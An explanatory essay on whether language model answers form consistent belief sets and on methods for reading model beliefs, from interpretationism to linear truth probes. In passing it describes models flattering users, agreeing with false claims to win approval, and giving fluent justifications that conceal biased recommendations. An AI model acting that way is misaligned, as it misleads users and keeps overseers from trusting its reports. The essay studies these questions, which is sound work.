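# Whether language model answers form consistent belief sets, and what compositional structure they have

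## Answers, beliefs and structure: the terms of the question

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. People ask them about geography, medicine and law, and tend to treat the replies as they would a person's, as reports of what the answerer believes. It is not settled whether they are right to do so. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, still describe "significant uncertainty" about whether notions such as belief usefully describe what the models do.

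A person's beliefs are mostly consistent with one another. They also seem to have parts that can be recombined. Someone who believes that Lyon is in France can use the same idea of Lyon to think about its trains or its weather. We can therefore ask whether a language model's answers are consistent with one another, and whether the states behind those answers have parts that recombine in this way. This section first sketches how a model produces an answer, then defines the terms that both questions need.

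### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The conversation so far and any instructions from the company that runs the model form one sequence of tokens, called the context. The model turns this sequence into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, in which information moves from earlier tokens to later ones. The output is a list of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary, adding up to 1. For the prompt "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

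A program then draws one token at random, weighted by the probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, follow the steps for the question "Who directed Fight Club?" The draw may produce "David". The program adds that word to the context and runs the model again, and this time the draw may produce "Fincher". Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers on different runs, even though the model hasn't changed. The probabilities also apply to tokens rather than claims. If each word in a fifty-word answer had a probability of 0.8, the whole answer would have a probability of about 0.000014, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model rates the answer as almost certainly false.

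The probabilities come from training, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across trillions of words of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) after each error. The pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Posttraining then uses sample replies and human rankings to make the model conversational and to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Herrmann and Levinstein write that the models become "better at telling users what they want to hear". An answer may therefore partly reflect what human raters liked.

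Many recent models are further trained to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The written steps become part of the context, so they affect every token that follows. But Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of the steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, so the steps may not be a record of how the model arrived at its answer.

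Each new conversation starts from the same state unless someone puts earlier text back into the context. An instance is a model together with the particular text in its context. Two instances of one model can give opposite answers, so it is not obvious whose beliefs the answers would be.

### What an answer states, and what it is to believe it

A proposition is the claim a sentence expresses, and it is true or false. Sentences in different words or languages can express the same proposition, as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon se trouve en France" do. Philosophers disagree about what propositions are made of. On one standard view, which Chalmers (2025) sets out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, they consist of concepts, much as sentences consist of words. On another, a proposition is the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) in which it is true,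 and such a set has no parts that match the words.

Philosophers call something truth-apt if it can be true or false. Answers to questions are usually truth-apt, but questions, greetings and commands ("Wake up!") are not. The logic textbook *Sentences*, from LibreTexts, contrasts the question "Are you sleepy yet?" with the reply "I am not sleepy". Much of what models write is not truth-apt. A recipe, for example, is mostly commands. Only the truth-apt parts of a model's output can be consistent or inconsistent in the sense that matters here.

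Belief is the state of taking a proposition to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that people can believe something without thinking about it at the time, since adults believe a vast number of things and only a few can be in mind at any moment. Chalmers applies this distinction between stored beliefs and current judgements to neural networks. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a network, the counterpart of that belief would lie in the weights, while a current judgement would lie in the network's momentary activity.

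Belief also differs from other attitudes to the same proposition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, whereas a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as desired. In Chalmers's example, an AI system that believes a war has broken out differs greatly from one that has a war as its goal, though the proposition is the same. Believing something also typically disposes one to act as if it were true, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this role in action as what commonly unifies beliefs as a category. There is dispute over how much of this a model must satisfy to count as having beliefs.

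Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are given as numbers from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain today has a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today. A belief set is the set of all propositions a subject believes at one time. A small one might contain only the propositions that it is Tuesday and that the shops are open.

### Three answers about Lyon

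Suppose someone puts three questions to a model and gets these answers:

- Lyon is in France.
- France is in Europe.
- Lyon is not in Europe.

Here "France" means the French mainland and "in" means wholly inside. Any two of the answers "Lyon is in France", "France is in Europe" and "Lyon is not in Europe" can be true together. The first two are both true in fact. The first and third would both be true if France were on another continent, and the second and third would both be true if Lyon were a city in Canada. But all three cannot be true together. Anything inside France is also inside whatever contains France, so the first two answers imply that Lyon is in Europe, which contradicts the third.

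A set of propositions is logically consistent if they can all be true together, and the Lyon answers cannot. Consistency is a property of the whole set, which makes it laborious to test. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, and even if every pair is consistent, there could be a conflict in one of the more than a million groups of three or more. Finding a conflict also does not show which answer is wrong. Dropping any one of the Lyon answers restores consistency, and logic alone gives no reason to drop one rather than another.

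The stipulation about the mainland is needed because France also includes Réunion, an island in the Indian Ocean. Someone who uses "France" for the whole country, and means by "France is in Europe" only that most of it is, could accept all three sentences without contradiction. Any charge of inconsistency therefore depends on how the words are interpreted.

Consistency is different from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are true. Suppose another model answers that Lyon is in Brazil, that Brazil is in Asia and that Lyon is in Asia. All three answers are false, but they are consistent, and the third follows from the first two. Checked against an atlas, this model gets none right, while the model that contradicted itself gets two out of three. Accuracy guarantees consistency only when every answer is true. An inconsistency therefore proves that at least one answer is false without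 the need for an answer key, which is useful where nobody knows the truth.

The contradictory answers raise a bigger problem for the question of belief than the false ones, because they make it hard to tell what to put in the belief set at all. People often hold false beliefs, and the answers about Brazil could be sincere but badly misinformed.

### When the answers are matters of degree

Credences have their own standard, probabilistic coherence, which requires a set of credences to obey the rules of probability. For example, a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow requires a credence of 0.3 that it will not. A forecaster who gives 0.7 and 0.5 is incoherent because the two add up to 1.2 rather than 1. The credence in "rain and wind" also cannot exceed the credence in "rain".

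At most two of the three answers about Lyon can be true together. If someone's credences in the answers are coherent, the credences add up to the expected number of true answers, which is at most 2. Someone who gives 0.9 to Lyon being in France and 0.9 to France being in Europe can therefore coherently give at most 0.2 to Lyon being outside Europe.

Credences of 0.6 in each of the three add up to 1.8, which is within the limit. Yet a subject with those credences who must answer yes or no, and who says yes to whatever seems more likely than not, will accept all three and contradict itself. Such middling credences would be strange for Lyon but ordinary for an obscure village and its district. So contradictory yes-or-no answers do not by themselves prove that the underlying credences are incoherent, and the consistency of answers and the coherence of credences need separate tests.

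### Parts and wholes

Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of the parts, and the way they are combined, determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) includes the example "Caesar conquered Gaul". Replacing "Caesar" with "Cicero" changes the sentence from true to false, because one part now has a different meaning. The arrangement of the parts also matters. "Big dogs and cats" has two readings because "big" can describe only the dogs or both the dogs and the cats.

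Systematicity means that the ability to represent one arrangement of parts goes with the ability to represent the others. In Millière and Buckner's example, anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". The usual explanation is that the representations themselves have parts that the thinker can rearrange.

English sentences are compositional whoever writes them, so a chatbot's well-formed prose does not show whether its internal states are compositional too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes an organism with one internal state for "P" and another for "P and Q", where the two states have nothing in common. A model like this might store "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Europe" as unrelated items, with no shared element for Lyon. Its answers might still be consistent if its training text was, but correcting one item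 would not change the other.

Beliefs built from parts can still contradict each other, depending on the kind of structure they have. If beliefs are stored as separate sentences, changing "the mountain peak is 15 km north of the river" to "20 km" alters nothing else until some process of inference works out the consequences. On a map, moving the mountain changes its distance from everything else at once. Maps are systematic too, since a map that can show the river north of the mountain can also show the reverse. A list of sentences can place Lyon inside France, France inside Europe and Lyon outside Europe, but no single map can show all three. The same entry counts this as a difficulty for the idea that human beliefs are map-like, because people do hold inconsistent views. Similarly, if a model contradicts itself about Lyon, and random token sampling is not the cause, then its answers probably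 do not come from a single map.

### Two questions about truth

The Lyon example assumed that a model's answers state propositions, which some deny. Millière and Buckner report that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on text never learns how language connects to the world, and so cannot produce meaningful output. If they are right, the three answers cannot be true or false, and they contradict one another only under the meanings a reader gives them.

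Whether our own sentence "the model believes that Lyon is in France" is true is a separate question. A printed atlas contains many true sentences, but nobody supposes that it believes them. A dog may well believe that its dinner is in the kitchen without ever having uttered a sentence.

Some philosophers hold that talk of belief is useful but not strictly true, even for people. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a milder position, which compares beliefs to the equator. We say something true about a country when we place it on the equator, even though the equator is not a physical line. Similarly, when we attribute a belief to someone, we say something true about a pattern in how that person behaves.

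Keeling and Street argue that researchers, who routinely attribute credences to language models, mean this literally. Researchers speak of a model's confidence about who directed a film, which is not a claim about tokens, so "the model is 75% confident" is hard to read as shorthand for the probability of the next token. Treating the number as merely a useful output, with no claim that it reflects a state of the model, fits badly with the stated aim of building honest models. It also fits badly with the worry, which several research groups have voiced, that a model might only imitate someone whose confidence is well judged. The case is reasonably strong as an account of what researchers mean, but it leaves open whether models have credences. Keeling and Street find it plausible that they do but consider the evidence inconclusive.

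Chalmers proposes avoiding part of the dispute by speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat that registers 60 degrees and aims at 70 would have them. It is easier to make true claims about a model's attitudes in this sense, but the claims are weaker, and probably too weak for someone who wants to know whether the model is sincere.

### Lying, and three views of belief

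Whether a model has beliefs matters in practice because it determines whether the model can be honest or dishonest. To lie, a speaker must say something they believe to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* calls this the untruthfulness condition. Suppose a model tells a user that Lyon is not in Europe. If the model believes this, it has made a mistake. If it believes that Lyon is in Europe and intends the user to believe otherwise, it has lied. If it has no beliefs, it has neither made a mistake in this sense nor lied.

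A test of honesty has to establish what a model believes before it can count lies. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the stakes with a company that might let a model interview job candidates and justify its recommendations. The justifications could be fluent and respectable even if the recommendations were based on race or gender. Checking for that means comparing what the model writes with what guides its recommendations.

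Researchers are split between three views on whether language models have beliefs. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its behaviour well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. A more demanding view requires the model to have an internal state that tracks truth and helps determine its output. On the most sceptical view, the answers may well express beliefs, but not the model's own.

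## The view that predictable behaviour is enough for belief

Interpretationists hold that any system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well enough by attributing beliefs to it, whatever is going on inside it. We do this with people. When a friend picks up an umbrella, we infer that she expects rain, and so we can predict that she might cancel a picnic. If interpretationists are right, we could find out that a chatbot has beliefs without learning anything new about its circuitry.

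### Dennett and Lewis

Daniel Dennett called the procedure the intentional stance. He introduced it in his 1971 article "Intentional Systems" and developed it in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), where he compared it with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the state of the thing's parts. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will do what its makers built it to do, as we assume an alarm clock will ring at the hour we set. Neither stance helps much against a chess computer, because an opponent can't trace its circuits or its program during a game. But the opponent can predict many of its moves by asking what a sensible player who wanted to win would do.

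Dennett held that a system is a believer in the full sense if we can reliably predict its behaviour by taking the intentional stance. To take this stance, we treat the system as rational and work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has had the chance to learn. We then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true.

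Philosophers debated this view in connection with neural networks long before ChatGPT. Tsvetkov recounts that some claimed beliefs and desires don't correspond neatly to anything in a network's computations, while others replied that the intentional stance could still help predict and explain what a network does.

David Lewis, in "Radical Interpretation" (1974), considered a harder version of the task. We know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out from them what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Each of these depends on the others. If Karl says "Es regnet" and opens an umbrella, he may believe that it is raining, want to stay dry and mean that it is raining, or he may believe that the sun is fierce, want shade and mean that it is sunny. Lewis proposed settling all three together, under several constraints. Karl's beliefs and desires must give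 him reasons for what he does, and they must be reasonable for someone with his history (a form of the principle of charity). He must mostly be trying to speak the truth, and fairly simple rules must generate the meanings of his sentences.

Lewis allowed facts about the inside of a person's head as evidence of what that person believes. Those who apply interpretationism to language models mostly follow Dennett and rely on behaviour alone, which makes the view easier to apply but more open to objections.

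### What Goldstein and Lederman's definition involves

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the approach to chatbots in "What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide". They adopt interpretationism as defined above, so the test of whether ChatGPT has beliefs and desires is how well we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in "Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?", give nearly the same definition, except that the supposition must explain the behaviour well. Predicting something is different from explaining it, since a falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it.

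Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she lands in Lyon on Friday and has to get to Grenoble. To apply the definition, an interpreter proposes that the chatbot believes that Lyon is in France and wants to help her. The interpreter also assumes that the chatbot is rational and knows the ordinary facts about France. The chatbot should therefore quote fares in euros, suggest French trains, and recommend a French phrasebook if she asks which one to pack. The interpreter checks these predictions against the replies and compares them with the predictions of rival hypotheses, including some that don't mention beliefs. If the first hypothesis does well enough, then by the definition the chatbot believes that Lyon is in France.

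Because the definition uses "if and only if", a system that passes has beliefs even if nobody ever finds anything inside it that stands for Lyon. It also follows that researchers could read the location of every French city from a system's internal activity, and the system would still have no beliefs if it failed.

In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein denies that such beliefs would be merely "as if" beliefs. He compares them to tectonic plates, arguing that whether plates exist depends on whether the best geological theory includes them, which depends on whether they help explain what geologists observe. Likewise, if the data of psychology are behaviour, beliefs exist if and only if the best theory of behaviour includes them. He and Lederman call this "objective interpretationism". It doesn't require structured internal representations, and Lederman and Mahowald emphasise that interpretationism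 doesn't require consciousness, sentience or intelligence either.

The blog's author replied that tectonic plates seem to be more than "as if" objects because geologists infer that they exist as causes. This is a fair point. Plates push up mountains, and a geologist who discovered that nothing solid was moving under the Himalayas would stop believing in plates, however useful the concept had been. Goldstein could answer that some good explanations don't cite a separate object as the cause. Inflation can explain a strike, for instance, though nobody expects it to be a separate part of the economy, as shops and factories are. Interpretationists and those who require an internal state disagree largely about whether belief is more like a plate or more like inflation.

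Goldstein also takes each conversation to be roughly its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. He thinks it a mistake to look for a single belief set for the whole model. On this view, if one conversation places Lyon in Europe and another places it outside, two agents disagree and neither has contradicted itself. But most conversations are short, and a single question and answer gives an interpreter very little evidence. The evidence would then have to include what the chatbot would have said next. Researchers can find this out by copying a conversation and asking each copy a different follow-up question.

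### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the behavioural test to define a new term, quasi-belief. A system quasi-believes that Lyon is in France if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses a separate term because most philosophers don't accept that the right sort of behaviour is sufficient for belief. Saying that a chatbot quasi-believes something therefore leaves open whether it believes it.

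The term "quasi-belief" is useful when it doesn't matter whether the model really has beliefs. A programmer may want to know whether a chatbot quasi-believes it is writing code for Windows or Linux, since that affects which commands it will use. If the chatbot quasi-believes that the machine runs Linux and quasi-desires to write code that works, we can predict that it will use Linux commands.

Chalmers argues that interpretation can begin with only a core of consistency, so a chatbot's erratic behaviour need not rule out quasi-beliefs altogether. On his view, a model lacks quasi-beliefs on subjects where its behaviour is too inconsistent, but it can have many on others. This seems right, if incomplete. We say that a friend has no settled view on free will without doubting that she has beliefs about her own address.

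Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a single prompt can invert a model's quasi-beliefs. He writes that they flip at once if someone tells the model to play a villain, and that what looked like a psychological state was only a prediction about what a helpful assistant would say. The objection is stronger for some attitudes than for others. A model playing a villain may well stop professing concern for animals. But a villain who plans to rob a bank in Lyon still has to book a train to France, and one who lies to the police about where Lyon is has to keep track of where it really is. If most of what the model treats as true about geography stays the same when it changes character, an interpreter can treat the villainy as a performance against a background of stable quasi-beliefs. If that changes too, Congdon has a good case against stable quasi-beliefs,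 at least ones that belong to the model and not to the character.

### From answering questions to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025) go much further in *Going Whole Hog*, defending the thesis that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with knowledge, beliefs, desires and plans. They start from what they regard as plain observations: ChatGPT understands us when we ask for the capital of France and tells us that it is Paris, and when we point out that it has named the wrong author for a book, it admits the mistake and corrects itself.

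Cappelen and Dever then argue from these abilities to knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals. Anything that reliably and correctly answers a range of questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and anything that knows something believes it. Answering a question is also an action, anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals. So a person who grants that ChatGPT answers questions has reason to grant the rest. These steps need only be reasonable inferences, of the kind we make about one another all the time. Cappelen and Dever don't claim that the steps follow from the nature of belief or action, and their argument doesn't rely on interpretationism or any other theory of mind.

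They have a good reply to the common complaint that a language model is "just autocomplete". A van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is just that. They also deny that poor performance shows the absence of a mind, since small children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts. An interpretationist can agree that ignorance and odd mistakes are compatible with belief, but would count errors as evidence against belief if they were so disordered that no set of beliefs and desires made sense of them.

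The argument depends mostly on its first step. Someone who doubts that ChatGPT has beliefs will also doubt that it understands questions, and will say only that it produces the words that a person who understood them might produce. Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to arguing that our ordinary descriptions of ChatGPT are neither loose talk nor pretence. Even if they are right, people can mean something literally and be wrong. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) endorses the claim that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions, and if so, the observations may be less plain than they seem. Pocket calculators raise a similar difficulty. They reliably give correct answers to many questions about sums, yet few people would say that they know arithmetic. Either a calculator doesn't really answer questions, and we need a reason to think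 ChatGPT does, or knowledge requires very little.

### Thermostats and chess programs

Interpretationists face the same objection, that their view attributes beliefs too easily. A thermostat set to 20 degrees behaves as if it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and, on a cold morning, believes that the room is colder than that. Chalmers concedes that simple systems can have quasi-beliefs, and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some. This is not a problem for him, because he does not claim that quasi-beliefs are beliefs, but it is a problem for Goldstein and Lederman, who say that the beliefs they attribute are real.

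One reply is that describing a system in terms of beliefs may not add anything. The rule "turn the heater on below 20 degrees" already predicts everything the thermostat does, so adding a belief and a desire makes the theory longer without predicting more. Dennett made the point with a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we knew that already. Wilder, in a blog post on what he calls "LLM psychology", likewise notes that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. For it to have beliefs, attributing beliefs and goals to it has to improve our predictions.

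This rules out beliefs in the lectern and probably the thermostat, but not in the chess program. Nobody can predict the program's moves by reading its code during a game, but anyone who plays chess can predict some of them by supposing that it has noticed a threat to its queen. Interpretationists should accept that it has a few beliefs about the position. Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that the view is compatible with very simple creatures having attitudes. A commenter on *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* adds that few people who hear that a thermostat "wants" a certain temperature will conclude that it can make long-term plans.

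So the objection is less of a problem for the theory than for the uses people hope to make of it. Belief in this sense is not enough for honesty. A chess program that believes its queen is in danger can't lie about it, because it cannot assert anything and has no beliefs about what its opponent believes. To call a chatbot a liar, we would also need to find intentions and beliefs about others' beliefs in its behaviour.

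### The lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by searching a database in which its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of, say, an hour's length. Each time the user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It converses as well as its programmers, but it does so only by matching strings of letters. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence, yet it must have beliefs if behaviour is enough for belief.

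Language models are not lookup tables. Millière and Buckner point out that the models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. Block's machine also could not be built. Even if each of 1,000 successive words allowed only two sensible choices, the database would need about 10<sup>301</sup> entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. This doesn't rescue the definition, because an account of what belief is should give the right result for imaginary machines as well as real ones.

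Some interpretationists accept that Block's machine would have beliefs, while others add a condition that could rule it out. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) takes from the philosopher William Child a distinction between pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough for belief, and supplemented interpretationism, on which it is enough only given certain background conditions. A supplemented interpretationist could require a system to work out its replies rather than retrieve them whole. This would exclude Block's machine and probably admit language models, but it makes the system's internal workings relevant. Opponents will ask why belief shouldn't also require an internal state that tracks the truth.

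Another reply uses the version of the definition that requires explanation. Assuming that the machine has beliefs predicts its answers very well, but the best explanation of why they are sensible is that the programmers wrote them. The beliefs that explain the conversation are therefore the programmers'. This reply seems better because it doesn't need an extra condition. However, a sceptic could argue that the people who wrote the training text explain a language model's good answers too. Unlike the machine's answers, the model's were not written in advance, but how much this difference matters is open to argument.

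### When two interpretations predict equally well

Wilder notes that an interpreter can make sense of any behaviour by supposing strange enough beliefs and desires. He concludes that we need some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. But even ordinary interpretations can fit the same behaviour equally well.

Suppose a chatbot advises a couple on whether to move their wedding indoors. It may have a credence of 0.8 in rain and count a wet wedding as a loss of 10 units, or have a credence of 0.4 and count a wet wedding as a loss of 20. The expected loss is 8 units in both cases, so it will recommend moving indoors whenever it counts the move as a loss of less than 8 units, and we can't work out which credence it has from any amount of its advice about this wedding.

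More varied choices can break the tie. We could ask the chatbot to choose between a prize if it rains and the same prize if a biased coin lands heads. Because the prize is the same, its value doesn't affect the choice. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a chatbot with a credence of 0.8 in rain should bet on rain, and one with a credence of 0.4 should bet on the coin. A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which Wilder cites, builds on this idea. It shows that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if it were maximising expected value according to some set of credences. The method only works if the prize is worth the same to the agent whether or not it rains. The agent's choices alone cannot establish this, so an interpreter has to assume it because it is reasonable.

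A more troubling problem is that different combinations of belief and desire can predict the same chatbot answer. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that people converse for reasons. We ask a question because we want to know something and believe that our hearer may know it. A chatbot that answers "Lyon is in France" might believe this and want to inform the user. Or it might have no view about Lyon, but believe that users approve of the sentence and want their approval. Researchers can separate these hypotheses by finding cases where users don't want to hear the truth. If a user insists that Lyon is in Spain, and the chatbot agrees but still plans her journey through France, the first hypothesis needs changing, perhaps by adding a desire to please.

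Two interpretations may predict behaviour equally well on every test. Dennett accepted this, and held that there is then no further fact about which one is correct. That is tolerable for small matters, since what people believe is often vague too. It is harder to accept if one interpretation makes a false answer a lie and the other makes it a mistake. An interpretationist has to allow that there might then be no fact about whether the model lied, even for someone who knew everything about it.

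### What would count against belief

Under interpretationism, a system can be fluent and still have no beliefs. Wilder describes an agent so disordered that its responses to one situation give no information about its responses to another. Such an agent has no beliefs on this view, even if each of its sentences is grammatical. Smolin and Wilder found that describing early language models as believers was not necessarily useful, but that it was useful for highly capable ones.

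Goldstein and Levinstein say in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the crucial question for an interpretationist is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be explained as promoting goals. It would count against belief if a chatbot placed Lyon in France when the user wrote politely and in Spain when she wrote curtly, unless some difference in its evidence or goals explained the change. It would also count against belief if a model's assertions had no bearing on its actions, as when a chatbot says that Lyon is in France and then routes every traveller through Madrid. Finally, if a simpler theory, such as a list of associations between words, predicted the replies just as well as a hypothesis about beliefs, the best theory of the behaviour would not mention beliefs.

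Wilder gives a more exact test for simple decisions. An agent's beliefs should sum up all its information about whatever it is uncertain of. Once we know its credence in rain, for example, learning whether it rained should not help us predict what it chose. If it does help, the agent was using information missing from the credence we attributed to it. Wilder reports that language models, especially strong ones, come close to passing in such tasks but do not fully pass, and that richer settings still need testing.

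On this view, a model can have false beliefs. One that consistently places Lyon in Brazil and Brazil in Asia does well, because we can predict what it will say next. A model that places Lyon in France, France in Europe and Lyon outside Europe is harder to interpret. If it gives all three answers in one conversation, and plans journeys sometimes as if Lyon were in Europe and sometimes as if it were not, an interpretationist should say that it has no settled belief about whether Lyon is in Europe. It could still believe that Lyon is in France, if its other replies fit that belief. It is less clear how much contradiction a whole belief set can contain, because "well enough" has no threshold, and because people also contradict themselves and nobody wants to deny that they have beliefs.

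## The view that belief needs an internal state that tracks truth

A chatbot that tells a user Lyon is in France may believe it, or may only have learned that users approve of the sentence. If its behaviour fits both possibilities, people who think belief needs an internal state can still look inside the model for evidence.

### Why look inside

Herrmann and Levinstein are looking for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence. The model must then use the tag, along with whatever else it has computed, to work out its output. Their argument is based on the evidence available. We have a great deal of human behaviour to go on but little access to the brain, and they say the reverse is true of language models. They don't claim that belief inherently requires such a mechanism. People explained one another's behaviour by beliefs long before anyone could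 look at a living brain, and many theories of belief require only the right pattern of preferences.

The usual ways of finding out what people believe also rely on rewards. One is to pay a forecaster by the Brier score. If she announces a probability of x for rain, she receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. A forecaster whose credence is 0.7 expects 79 cents if she announces 0.7 but only 70 cents if she claims to be certain of rain, so she does better by being honest. A language model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about money. However, researchers with access to a model's weights can read every number inside it, change any of them, and run it again from exactly the same starting point, which no neuroscientist can do with a person.

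The claim that interpretationists have little behaviour to go on is much weaker than it was in 2024, when Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that language models don't engage in long-term planning. Two years later, Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a task into subgoals, write and test code across many files, and try again when a plan fails. But a longer record of behaviour may still leave it unclear whether a model believes something or is only saying what the user wants to hear, and reading its internal states would be most useful in those cases.

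Some sceptics think it is hopeless to look for an internal state that tracks truth, because models are trained only to predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a process selects for with how the resulting system succeeds. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, and it produced humans who are often right about where to find water. Likewise, accurate information about Lyon helps a model predict text about Lyon. This reply shows only that a model could track truth, and experiments are needed to determine whether any model does.

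### How a probe works

Most of the experiments use probes. To train one, researchers label sentences they already know to be true or false, such as "Lyon is in France" and "Lyon is in Spain". They feed each sentence to the language model and record its internal activity at a chosen layer, usually at or near the end of the sentence, because the model hasn't processed all the words before then. This activity is a list of thousands of numbers. The probe receives only this list and the label, not the sentence.

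A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the list had only two numbers, "Lyon is in France" produced (2, 1) and "Lyon is in Spain" produced (−1, 1), and the probe's weights were 1.5 and 0, with a constant of 0. The totals would be 3 and −1.5, which the standard function converts to probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.18. Training adjusts the weights until true sentences get high probabilities and false ones get low ones. Researchers then test the probe on sentences that were not used in training.

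We can picture each list of numbers as a point in space. The probe's weights pick out a direction in that space, and the probe gives higher probabilities to sentences that lie further along it. If true sentences on every subject lie towards one end and false ones towards the other, researchers call it a truth direction. The method is a little like guessing from a brain scan whether someone believes what she is reading. In both cases, a good guess shows that the information is present, but not that the brain or the model uses it.

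### Accuracy, and the sentences with "not"

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions that a state should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. If we explain a model's good answers by its beliefs, those beliefs should be mostly true. Herrmann and Levinstein chose this requirement after considering a weaker one, that beliefs only be reasonable, since a model trained on falsehoods might reasonably believe them. They rejected the weaker requirement because it is hard to say which falsehoods a system should believe after training on most of the good text on the internet. They don't require accuracy about everything. A test of a model should begin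 with plain facts, just as someone interpreting a foreign speaker begins with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy.

Accuracy is limited as a test of whether a probe detects truth, because researchers can label only settled, unambiguous claims, and many other properties coincide with truth on such claims. A probe that detected whether most Westerners believe a sentence, or whether a reader could easily verify it online, would score nearly as well as one that detected truth, but it would fail on the disputed questions we wanted it for.

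This happened in a simple form to Azaria and Mitchell, who in 2023 trained probes that separated true from false statements with high accuracy. Their data included sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but no negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein rebuilt the probes and tested them on negated sentences. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. It stayed poor even when they added some other negated sentences to the training data, so the probes were not detecting a general mark of truth.

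### Coherence, and what else is coherent

Coherence requires beliefs to be logically consistent, or close to it, and credences to roughly obey the rules of probability. The method should give a sentence and its paraphrase the same reading, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should match "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work on compound sentences. If it can read the model's view of "Paris is in France" and of "Proust was a French author", it should be able to read the model's view of the two joined by "and". Without coherence, we could say only how the model reacts to one way of writing about Proust, not what it believes about him.

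As with logical consistency, testing for coherence doesn't require an answer key. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but we know that a coherent subject's credences in the two must add up to 1. Burns and colleagues built a method on this in 2022, called contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without any labels. It takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives the two sentences probabilities p and q, training tries to minimise

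(1 − p − q)² + (the smaller of p and q)².

The first part penalises the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second part discourages the probe from satisfying the first by giving 0.5 to everything. It adds a penalty of 0.25 for readings of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme numbers even if the model is unsure, so the numbers can't be the model's credences. At best they show which of the two sentences the model takes to be true.

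Burns and colleagues reported accuracies that were often above 80%. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether the sentences are true. A probe that gave 0.99 to every sentence without a "not" and 0.01 to every sentence with one would incur almost no penalty, and its accuracy would equal the share of sentences without a "not" that were true. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activity to hide which sentence of a pair had the "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on Meta's LLaMA 30b with simple facts and their negations, the penalty was tiny but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the method doesn't identify which of its two groups is the true one and experimenters use whichever labeling gives the higher accuracy.

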